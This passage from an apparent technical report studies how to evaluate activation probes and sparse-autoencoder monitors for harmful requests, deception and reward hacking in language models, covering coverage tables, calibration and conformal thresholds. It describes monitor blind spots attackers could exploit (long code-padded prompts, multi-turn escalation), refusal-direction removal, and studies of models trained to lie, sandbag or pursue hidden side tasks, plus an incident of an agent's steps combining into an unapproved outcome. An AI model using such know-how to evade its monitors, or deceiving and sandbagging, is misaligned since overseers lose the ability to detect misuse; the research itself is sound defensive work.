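A classifier that sees only the text gives a baseline for the probe. Wang and colleagues used one that counts words and short phrases, and its accuracy was between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%. A near-perfect probe score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects more than wording. The experiment with the bread was still needed to show that the probe relied on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different features.

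The baseline is more informative on data unlike the training set. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-based classifier on the same synthetic texts as their probes, and it did far worse than the probes on six outside test sets. The probes must have picked up something beyond vocabulary, though this could still include tone or topic. A language model that reads the text is a tougher comparison. If it does as well as the probe, the only advantage of using activations may be that it takes less compute, which can be reason enough to use them.

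Another comparison, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, uses arbitrary labels to test whether the probe is flexible enough to memorise its training data. A linear probe on activations of *d* numbers can perfectly separate almost any *d* + 1 examples, whatever their labels. The activations in McKenzie and colleagues' study had 8,192 numbers and the training set had about 8,000 texts, so a linear probe could probably have fitted random labels without error, and a perfect training score would not be evidence that it detects the intended concept.

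If a coin toss decided each text's label, any probe would score about 50% on held-out texts. A better control tosses one coin per topic and gives every text on that topic the same label. If the probe predicts these labels on new texts nearly as well as it predicts harm, it can memorise topics, and its harm score may depend on doing so. If it does much worse, memorisation is a less likely explanation for its harm score. This check would not detect a probe that relies on alarming words, because a probe can learn that simple pattern without memorising anything.

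### Intervening on the representation

The checks so far test whether the score tracks the concept. To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researcher intervenes on the activations while the model is running and observes its behaviour. The intervention either adds a multiple of the direction, **x** + α**v**, or removes the component along it, **x** − (**v** · **x**)**v** for a **v** of length one. The control is a random direction of the same length, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model.

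In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in many chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the models use the direction to decide whether to refuse, but not that it would make a good monitor for harm. A monitor most needs to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and those might well score low on a refusal direction.

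A failed intervention doesn't disqualify a monitor either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an internal feature could help detect lies even if it is only a by-product of lying. Intervention matters more when a developer wants to claim something about how the model works, such as that it has a plan to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes concept directions designed to track a model's reasoning about exploits and to intervene on it. Its probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they can't be detecting an exploit in the model's answer.

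### High-stakes interactions

McKenzie and colleagues tried to keep surface cues out of their data. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message that a person in each might send, keeping the two messages as similar as possible in wording and length. The researchers also removed texts dominated by telltale words. They trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and requests for harmful help. Five of the datasets contained natural text, and the sixth, on the use of software tools, was synthetic.

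The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the computation, but the largest monitors did better. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Both results are far short of 90% recall at a 0.091% false alarm rate. The test sets also contained no ambiguous cases. McKenzie and colleagues report that training on 256 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC above 0.97.

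The team also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand, which exposed three weaknesses:

- *Signal words.* The probe called a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit high-stakes, and changed its verdict when the researchers deleted "emergency". Respectable words had the opposite effect, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".
- *Humour.* Joking about a dangerous subject could lower the score.
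- *Mixed contexts.* A request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by one for instructions on harassing people in the street, scored lower than the second part deserved.

The signal-word failure is the most discouraging because it persisted even after an attempt to remove such words from the training data. Hand-picked prompts can't show how common any of these failures would be in real traffic, so the developer has to sample that traffic to find out.

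### Goodfire's direction for reward hacking

Goodfire markets an interpretability product for language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that activation monitors work. Its researchers used the difference-in-means method on simple synthetic examples of code to find a reward-hacking direction. To check that the direction represented cheating, they looked for internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a machine-learning system that secretly stored information it would need later in the task.

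Neither passage is code, so the direction isn't just responding to a quirk of the training examples. But a model reading these passages about cheating is not itself cheating, and a probe for the topic would respond to them just as strongly as a probe for the act. The test set lacks examples of an honest agent working on a task that involves cheating, such as summarising a paper on reward hacking or repairing a test that other agents had exploited. The strongest examples also provide little evidence about activations near the threshold, where a monitor makes most of its mistakes.

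Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. The second claim would matter a great deal to a developer whose models no longer write out their plans, but it depends heavily on the labels. If the written reasoning looks innocent, labelling the agent's behaviour as cheating requires other evidence, such as a known solution copied word for word. Without that evidence, an extra alert could equally be a false alarm. A developer considering such a monitor should ask how many extra alerts it raised and how many of them could be confirmed from the agents' actions.

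A monitor can also learn to detect the source of its training examples instead of the intended concept. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a monitor on activations from two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on ordinary data and one on reward hacking. Such a monitor could learn to recognise the fine-tuning instead of the reward hacking. The paper partly addresses this problem by testing the monitor on versions trained with between 5 and 90% hacking data. A version fine-tuned on equally unusual but harmless data would be a stronger control.

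### Deception and the problem of belief

A labeller can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it. But whether a model's statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and perhaps on what it is trying to achieve, and neither is visible in the text.

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector of *strategic deception*, meaning a systematic attempt to cause false beliefs to achieve something. A model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be carrying out a trained reflex. Role-play makes labelling harder still. When researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it replied with a piece of fiction that included a description of its posture. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, but it is doubtful that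 the model was trying to fool anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. After the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI are more hopeful. They drop intent from the definition and look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false. They train their probes mostly on examples in which the conversation itself shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, such as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They then tested the probes on cases where the text doesn't show this. Two models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals both denied having a goal that only one of them had, so one model's denials were lies and the other's were honest. The probe separated the two sets of denials with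 an AUROC of 0.995, which a monitor that reads only the denials could not do.

Smith and colleagues had considered this change of label and expected it to help only partly, because falsehood also depends on belief. The results partly support this. On one model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that context, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This defence is reasonable but risky, because if every missed lie can be reclassified as a sincere mistake, no result can count against the probe. Across the eight models, simply comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model was asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well as the probe (median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

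Seven of those eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), whose own detectors did much worse. The AISI researchers trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and looked for signs of each belief in the written reasoning. They also checked some of the models for behaviour that the belief would explain. For example, a model trained to believe the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating into French. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest statements it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained with hidden beliefs.

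Better probes and more varied training data may account for much of the improvement since then. But both teams used written reasoning to decide which denials to count as lies, so their tests largely left out lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. Developers most need an activation monitor for those lies. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies that some method can detect.

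How much this matters depends on the use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A developer with the weak hope can often avoid labelling beliefs. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents carrying out hidden side tasks, where the label depends on what the agent did. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The agents were following instructions to pursue the side task, so the result may not carry over to a model that sabotages its work unprompted.

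A developer can also narrow the concept the probe is meant to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions in the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. On a test of lying under pressure, the standard wording gave an AUROC of 0.374, while wording about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Even 0.697 is a poor score, and it is probably optimistic because they picked the better wording after seeing the results. Still, "lies to a customer about a failed payment" is a better target than "deception" for both labellers and the probe. Neither approach is enough for a developer who wants to state in a safety case that a model has no hidden goal. That claim needs evidence about belief, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach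 of current methods.

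## Measuring coverage: which cases the tool misses

A monitor can detect the right concept and still miss a whole class of cases. Suppose a probe catches 98 of every 100 requests for malware that arrive as single English messages, but none of those that a user spreads over twenty turns. A developer who tests it only on single messages will report a miss rate of 2%, which is correct for single messages and worthless for the rest. Such gaps can occur in three places:

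- *Coverage of harms* is the range of subtypes the tool detects. A monitor for cyber misuse should catch phishing and ransomware as well as network break-ins.
- *Coverage of contexts* is the range of settings in which it detects them, such as long documents, other languages, conversations of many turns and agent work.
- *Coverage of concepts* matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It depends on whether the dictionary has a feature for the concept, and whether that feature is active on every instance.

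When a tool misses certain harms or contexts, the developer can often fix this by adding training examples of them. Missing concepts are harder to fix, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without labels and the developer has little control over which concepts get a feature.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In *feature splitting*, an SAE divides one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". A monitor that used only one of these features would miss the words covered by the other. Once someone notices the split, it is fairly harmless, because the monitor can raise an alert when either feature is active.

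*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "weapon" by the direction (1, 0) and "nerve agent" by the direction (0, 1). Every nerve agent is a weapon, so a request for one has the activation (1, 1), while a request for any other weapon has (1, 0). If each feature's direction must have length one, an SAE can rebuild (1, 1) exactly in two ways:

| | Direction of the "nerve agent" feature | Features active on a nerve agent request | Sum of feature values |
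|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (0, 1) | "weapon" at 1, "nerve agent" at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) | "nerve agent" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training penalises the sum of the feature values, so it favours absorption. The SAE then computes the "weapon" feature as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for a gun request and 0 for a nerve agent request. A monitor built on the "weapon" feature would miss the most dangerous requests it was meant to catch. Reading the texts on which the feature is active wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be about weapons.

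Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE feature seemed to detect words starting with "s", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead, and switching that feature off made the model worse at naming the letter. The researchers measured absorption as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of cases that a plain probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases in which the main feature is weakly active or several other features share the concept. First letters are very different from harmful intent, but they are useful for testing because the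 right answer is known for every word.

An operator could try to fix both problems by combining features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match each human concept to a small set of features and treat the concept as present if any of them is active. These sets matched the human labels better than single features did. Larger dictionaries improved the match, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the researchers changed only that concept. The experiments used image models, so the best dictionary size may differ for text. The method also needs labelled examples of the concept, and anyone who has those can train a probe instead.

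### SAE features compared with plain probes

The evidence mostly favours the probe. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the correct labels are known. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while plain linear probes averaged 0.974. The probe figure covers only the 4,096 most frequent features, and harmful concepts are rare, so the probe's lead might be smaller on the concepts a monitor has to detect.

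Newer SAEs have not closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the SAEs it was compared with on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but was only marginally better than the older SAEs on 113 classification datasets that Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used in 2025. This result is consistent with the group's conclusion that SAE features offer little advantage on those datasets.

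By contrast, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that probes using SAE features outperformed probes on the raw activations when little computation was available at the time of use. When more computation is available, they recommend adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations. Their SAE-based probes still learn from labelled examples, so the result doesn't support using a single feature with a plausible label as a monitor.

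A plain probe is the sensible default for a harm that the developer can already describe and label, and an SAE feature should be used instead only if it beats the probe on the same test cases. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern only known concepts, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has specified.

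### The Gemini probe study

The study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind is unusually informative about coverage of contexts because it reports errors separately for each kind of input. It tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes did not read the model's replies.

The published count includes 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. It leaves out the harmless security requests that the researchers say they also trained on. They chose thresholds on short attacks and short ordinary traffic, then tested on nine datasets. To make the test harder, they used ordinary prompts about coding for testing and about other subjects for validation.

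The training set contained no long prompts, since training on them cost 22 times as much. For the long test prompts, the researchers surrounded a request with software code until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious.

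The researchers compared linear probes with probes that first pass each activation through a small neural network. Some of these use attention pooling, and others keep the highest token score. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score, to design two more probes. They selected the attention probe with ten-token windows for further experiments. The table gives the main results, except those from the tests with disguised attacks.

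| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk | Published test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
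| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 1.72% | 6.56% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging diluted the harmful tokens, as in the earlier pooling example. Attention pooling is meant to help by giving suspicious tokens more weight, but long inputs contain too many ordinary tokens for this to work well. For 50 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight among 900,000 ordinary ones, each must weigh as much as 18,000 ordinary tokens. In a prompt with 950 ordinary tokens, each would need to weigh only as much as 19. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as raising too many alerts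 on long inputs, but in these results it raised no false alarms and missed slightly more than seven in eight attacks.

Better pooling fixed the failures on long prompts without any long training examples. It helped much less with multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed more than a quarter of them. This may be partly because 41 training examples are too few to show how a conversation escalates. These attacks are also harder to detect because no single passage need look malicious, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of them.

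A low miss rate in a given context is evidence of coverage only if the false alarm rate in that context is acceptable. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it also raised alerts on three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly detecting the topic of security.

The last column combines the errors on all nine test sets, with by far the most weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3.03%, yet their combined errors look similar, at 3.53% and 2.64%. A developer who compared only these averages could have deployed a monitor that an attacker would defeat by pasting in some code.

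### Newer results from agent work

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and the study covered neither agents nor harmful replies. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) cover both for Beam, a Reflection AI model, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. They trained it on 52,387 conversations, mostly long records of agent work, in which a language model had labelled individual passages as harmful or harmless.

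The researchers set one threshold so that at most 1% of harmless validation conversations would raise an alert, and a second that allowed 5%. On the test data, the results depended heavily on where the conversations came from:

| Source of test conversations | Harmful caught (1% setting) | Harmless flagged (1% setting) | Harmful caught (5% setting) | Harmless flagged (5% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
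| Generated by the researchers' attack system | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan (agent work) | 77.0% | 1.75% | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| Handshake (single-turn conversations) | 93.2% | 3.61% | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| All sources | 80.2% | 0.98% | 94.1% | 5.44% |

At the stricter setting, recall was nearly 20 percentage points lower on deployment data than on the researchers' own synthetic conversations. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would expect to miss about one harmful conversation in 13, but would miss more than one in four on data similar to the deployment data. Even the stricter setting allows a false alarm rate about ten times the 0.091% limit calculated earlier for the invented service.

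At the stricter setting, the probe also caught more of the harmful passages written by users (71.4%) than of those written by the model (62.3%). It became worse at separating harmful passages from harmless ones as the text before them grew longer, although only 29 test conversations reached 128,000 tokens.

The Gemini probes performed poorly on inputs longer than their training examples, whereas Reflection AI's probe did worse on shorter inputs. At the looser setting, it caught 78.7% of 1,000 isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark, compared with 94.7% of harmful requests within agent work. The two sets of requests differ in content as well as length, so the lack of surrounding context may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a monitor that works on complicated cases will also work on simple ones.

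Training and testing both excluded passages on which the labelling procedure did not reach a clear verdict, so none of these figures cover borderline cases. Tests that score an agent's steps one at a time would also miss harms that arise only from the sequence. OpenAI reports an incident in which each of a long-running model's steps could look acceptable, but together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It now argues that evaluations should match the length of tasks in real deployment.

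### Building a coverage table

A coverage table has one row for each subtype of harm and one column for each context. Existing catalogues can supply the rows. Alfano and colleagues, for example, took theirs from MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks, two public collections of attack techniques, and used them to guide which test conversations to generate. They also decided where the boundary lies for each technique, treating writing a security patch as always harmless, stealing passwords as always harmful, and scanning a network as dependent on the purpose. The columns should come from a sample of the service's own traffic, which shows how long the conversations are, which languages people use and how often agents are involved.

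Each cell then needs the number of harmful test cases, the number caught at the threshold that will be used in deployment, and a confidence interval. A suitable choice is the Wilson interval, which works for small samples and for recall near 100%. If the monitor catches a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

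Here is a table for the invented service, with 1,000 harmful test cases:

| | Single message | Long document | Many turns | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 388 of 400 (95–98%) | 76 of 80 (88–98%) | 45 of 60 (63–84%) | 18 of 20 (70–97%) |
| Phishing | 291 of 300 (94–98%) | 19 of 20 (76–99%) | 24 of 30 (63–90%) | No cases |
| Network intrusion | 57 of 60 (86–98%) | 9 of 10 (60–98%) | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 2 of 10 (6–51%) |

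The monitor catches 935 of the 1,000 cases, an overall recall of 93.5%. The interval is 92 to 95%, which is above the service's requirement of 90%. But only two of the 12 cells have an interval entirely above 90%. Three have an interval entirely below it, six have an interval that includes it, and one cell is empty. Overall recall is high because single messages make up 760 of the cases.

Real traffic may not have the same mix of cases as the test set. If 40 of the service's 100 daily harmful exchanges were agents breaking into networks, and the other 60 resembled the rest of the test set, the monitor would catch about 65 a day instead of 93 or 94. An empty cell, with no test cases, is worse in one respect, because the monitor's performance there has no effect on the average. A developer should report that performance as unknown rather than fill the cell with the average of its neighbours.

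Filling the cells takes many cases. To conclude with 95% confidence that recall in a cell is at least 90%, the developer needs 29 cases with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Twelve cells therefore need at least 348 cases, and testing each cell in ten languages would need at least 3,480. Few developers will test that many, but they can merge cells that they have good reason to think are similar, and test most heavily where the harm would be severe or the traffic is large. A developer who merges cells should say so, because the merged figure is an average and, like the overall figure, can hide low recall in one of the cells.

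The intervals also assume the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide much less information than ten different requests. Alfano and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related conversations. For the Gray Swan data at the looser setting, this gave a standard error of 3.6 percentage points on recall, more than twice what the same number of independent cases would give.

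Published results don't always make clear how many cases a miss rate is based on. Nearly all the miss rates that Kramár and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 231 for long attacks and 259 for multi-turn attacks, but the paper lists 1,718 and 320 test cases. The researchers removed long prompts built on requests that were also in the training data, which may explain much of the difference for long attacks. The interval around the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate on long attacks is 1.5 to 6.1% with 231 cases, but would be 2.3 to 3.9% with 1,718. For multi-turn attacks, the interval with 259 cases is 21 to 32%, and even the low end is high enough to conclude that the probe covers them poorly.

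A second table should give false alarm rates for harmless exchanges in each context. Without it, the linear probe that flagged three-quarters of harmless security conversations would look like the best monitor for multi-turn attacks.

### Harms that nobody has listed

A coverage table cannot include harms that nobody has thought of, so developers cannot measure recall on them directly, and no test can support a claim that a monitor catches "all misuse". Developers can still measure how well a monitor extends to harms it was not trained on. They remove every example of one subtype, such as phishing, from the training data, retrain the probe and test it on phishing, then repeat this for each subtype. If recall on phishing falls from 97% to 60%, the monitor depends on having seen examples and will probably do badly on the next new harm too. The test probably overestimates recall on new harms,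 because known subtypes may resemble one another more than they resemble new ones.

Some researchers expect probes for broad concepts to generalise to more cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their lie-detection probes generalised well to situations extremely unlike the training data, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. If a new kind of fraud still requires the model to say what it believes to be false, such a probe could detect it without training on examples of that fraud. However, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes and found that performance depended heavily on the wording of the training instructions, which is a reason for caution. A deception probe also can't detect harms that involve no deception, such as a model openly following a malicious user's instructions.

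SAEs may be more useful here than as monitors. *Position* points out that they learn concepts nobody specified in advance, so an investigator can search the features active in suspicious exchanges for a pattern no one was testing for. If the investigator finds one, the developer can collect examples and train a probe. The search can only add rows to the table. Finding no suspicious feature is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because the SAE may have absorbed the concept into other features or never learned it.

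Reviewers could look for missed harm more directly by reading random exchanges, but this would be too slow on the hypothetical service. Each day, 10 of the 989,911 exchanges that raise no alert are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 of them to find one. User complaints, outside investigations and reviews of suspended accounts are likely to reveal new harms faster. OpenAI builds new evaluations from its own incidents, which at least ensures that a known failure gets its own test.

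The incident record can also show roughly how incomplete the list of incident types is. In 1953, I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published an estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new type. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If a developer has confirmed 200 incidents and six types have occurred only once, about 3% of further incidents should be of types not yet on the list. This assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which won't hold if attackers change their methods. The estimate also counts only incidents that somebody noticed. If most reports come from the monitor itself, the types it cannot detect will be missing from the record, and the estimate will be too low.

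## Calibrating scores for rare events

A coverage table records which harmful exchanges raise an alert. A reviewer who opens an alert also wants to know how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The monitor's score gives that probability only if the monitor is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of exchanges scoring 0.9 are harmful.

To check this, a developer can draw a *reliability diagram*. The developer sorts labelled exchanges into bins by score and plots each bin's mean score against the share of its exchanges that are harmful. The points of a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

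ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|,

where bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* exchanges, *c̄*_b is its mean score and *ȳ*_b its harmful share. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score *c*ᵢ and its label *y*ᵢ (1 or 0):

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better for both.

### Why the average looks excellent

Suppose a monitor just meets the invented service's requirements and raises 1,000 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. It gives every alert a score of 0.9 and everything else a score of 0.00001.

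| | Exchanges | Score | Truly harmful | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 0.9 | 90 (9%) | 0.00081 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 0.00001 | 10 (0.001%) | Almost 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.0008, yet the scores on the alerts that reviewers see are ten times too high. Alerts make up a thousandth of the traffic, so their error barely affects the ECE.

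Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that ECE is small whenever most probabilities are small, even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. A classifier can also get a perfect ECE by giving every case the base rate. On the invented service, a monitor could do this by scoring everything 0.0001, and it would detect nothing. It would also have a better (lower) Brier score than the monitor in the table, at 0.00010 against 0.00075. If the developer corrects the alerts' score to 0.09, the working monitor's Brier score falls to 0.000092, only slightly below the other's 0.000100. *TCE* (2023) reports a similar problem on real data about web pages, where positive cases were rare. Several classifiers had a small ECE, but a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none was well calibrated.

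The developer should therefore measure calibration among the high scores alone. Lane describes variants of ECE that count only cases above a cut-off, or only the *k* highest-scoring cases. For the alerts in the table, such a measure gives an error of 0.81. Where people review every alert, it takes little extra work because their verdicts supply the labels. One day's 1,000 alerts are enough to estimate the share that are real to within about two percentage points.

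A monitor that ranks cases well can still be poorly calibrated, so calibration needs its own check. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict when language models rely on misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The monitor with the highest AUROC, a measure of ranking, combined activations with other features. It also had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.171, compared with 0.091 for a simpler monitor based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

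### Correcting for the base rate

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated on its test data and still produce scores that are far too high in use, because harmful cases are much more common in most test sets. The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often harmful exchanges get that score than harmless ones do. On an evenly split test set, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1. If a probe calibrated on that set gives 0.9, the odds afterwards are 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9. On the service, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 9 gives 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. For an alert to be more likely real than not, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9,999,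 which corresponds to a score above 0.9999 on the balanced test set. Few test sets contain enough cases to show whether a score that extreme is calibrated.

The calculation assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and actual use, so harmful exchanges get each score equally often in both, and so do harmless ones. This assumption often fails because developers tend to fill the harmless half of a test set with difficult cases. Suppose 2% of the harmless test cases score about 0.9 but only 0.1% of ordinary traffic does. The true likelihood ratio is then 180 instead of 9, and the probability of harm is 1.8%. If real attackers phrase their requests more innocently than the test cases, the calculation overstates the probability of harm instead. The corrected figure is a much better guess than 0.9, but a developer should still compare it with what reviewers find.

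### Recalibrating with logistic scaling

With labelled data from the service, the developer can correct the scores directly. *Logistic scaling*, which John Platt introduced in 1999, replaces a probe's score with

*p* = σ(*az* + *c*),

where *z* is the raw score before the sigmoid. The developer chooses *a* and *c* to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples that played no part in training. A value of *a* below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and *c* moves all of them up or down. The base-rate correction is the special case with *a* = 1 and *c* = ln(1/9,999) = −9.21. A score of 0.9 has *z* = 2.20, and σ(2.20 − 9.21) is again 0.09%.

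A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain about one harmful case, which is far too few to fit *a* and *c*. It is more practical to fit them on every confirmed harmful case plus a random sample of ordinary traffic, and then adjust *c* for the true base rate.

Recalibrating with two numbers can only correct the scores on average. If the scores are too high for agent work and too low for single messages, the errors can cancel and the overall diagram will look fine, so the developer needs a separate diagram for each context. Recalibration also can't help a monitor catch more harm, because as long as *a* is positive, the exchanges stay in the same order and the 1,000 most suspicious are the same as before.

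### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Some developers need a limit on misses but don't need probabilities. *Conformal* methods use labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps misses within such a limit, whatever the scores represent. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), for example, sets the threshold for warning a pilot so that the system misses at most a chosen share of the flights that become unsafe.

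For a monitor, the developer scores *n* harmful exchanges that played no part in training and sorts them from lowest to highest. A new harmful exchange is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions around them. If the threshold is the lowest of the *n* scores, and the monitor alerts on anything at or above it, the chance of a miss is at most 1/(*n* + 1). For a miss rate of 1%, *n* must therefore be at least 99. With 98 cases, even the lowest score leaves a chance of up to 1/99, which is just over 1%, and the only threshold with the guarantee is one that flags everything. *CORA* (2026), which uses the method to limit harmful actions by agents that operate phones, expresses the same idea by adding one imaginary failure to the count:

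(failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of cases the developer might have collected. With 99 cases and the lowest score as the threshold, there is still a 14% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) met the same problem with false alarms. A threshold set on 112 harmless streams for a 1% rate produced 3.5% in one test. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the particular threshold needs more cases:

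*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − target).

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives this formula for false alarms, where a 5% limit requires 59 independent harmless cases. Applying the same formula to misses, a 1% limit requires 299 harmful cases.

All of this requires *exchangeable* data: shuffling the labelled cases together with the new ones must not change the probability of any outcome. Otherwise, a new case isn't equally likely to land in every position. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. The activation probe had the 18.7% rate, and an excess that large would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same source. Misuse monitors are especially vulnerable to such differences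 because people who want to evade them have a reason to write requests unlike the labelled ones.

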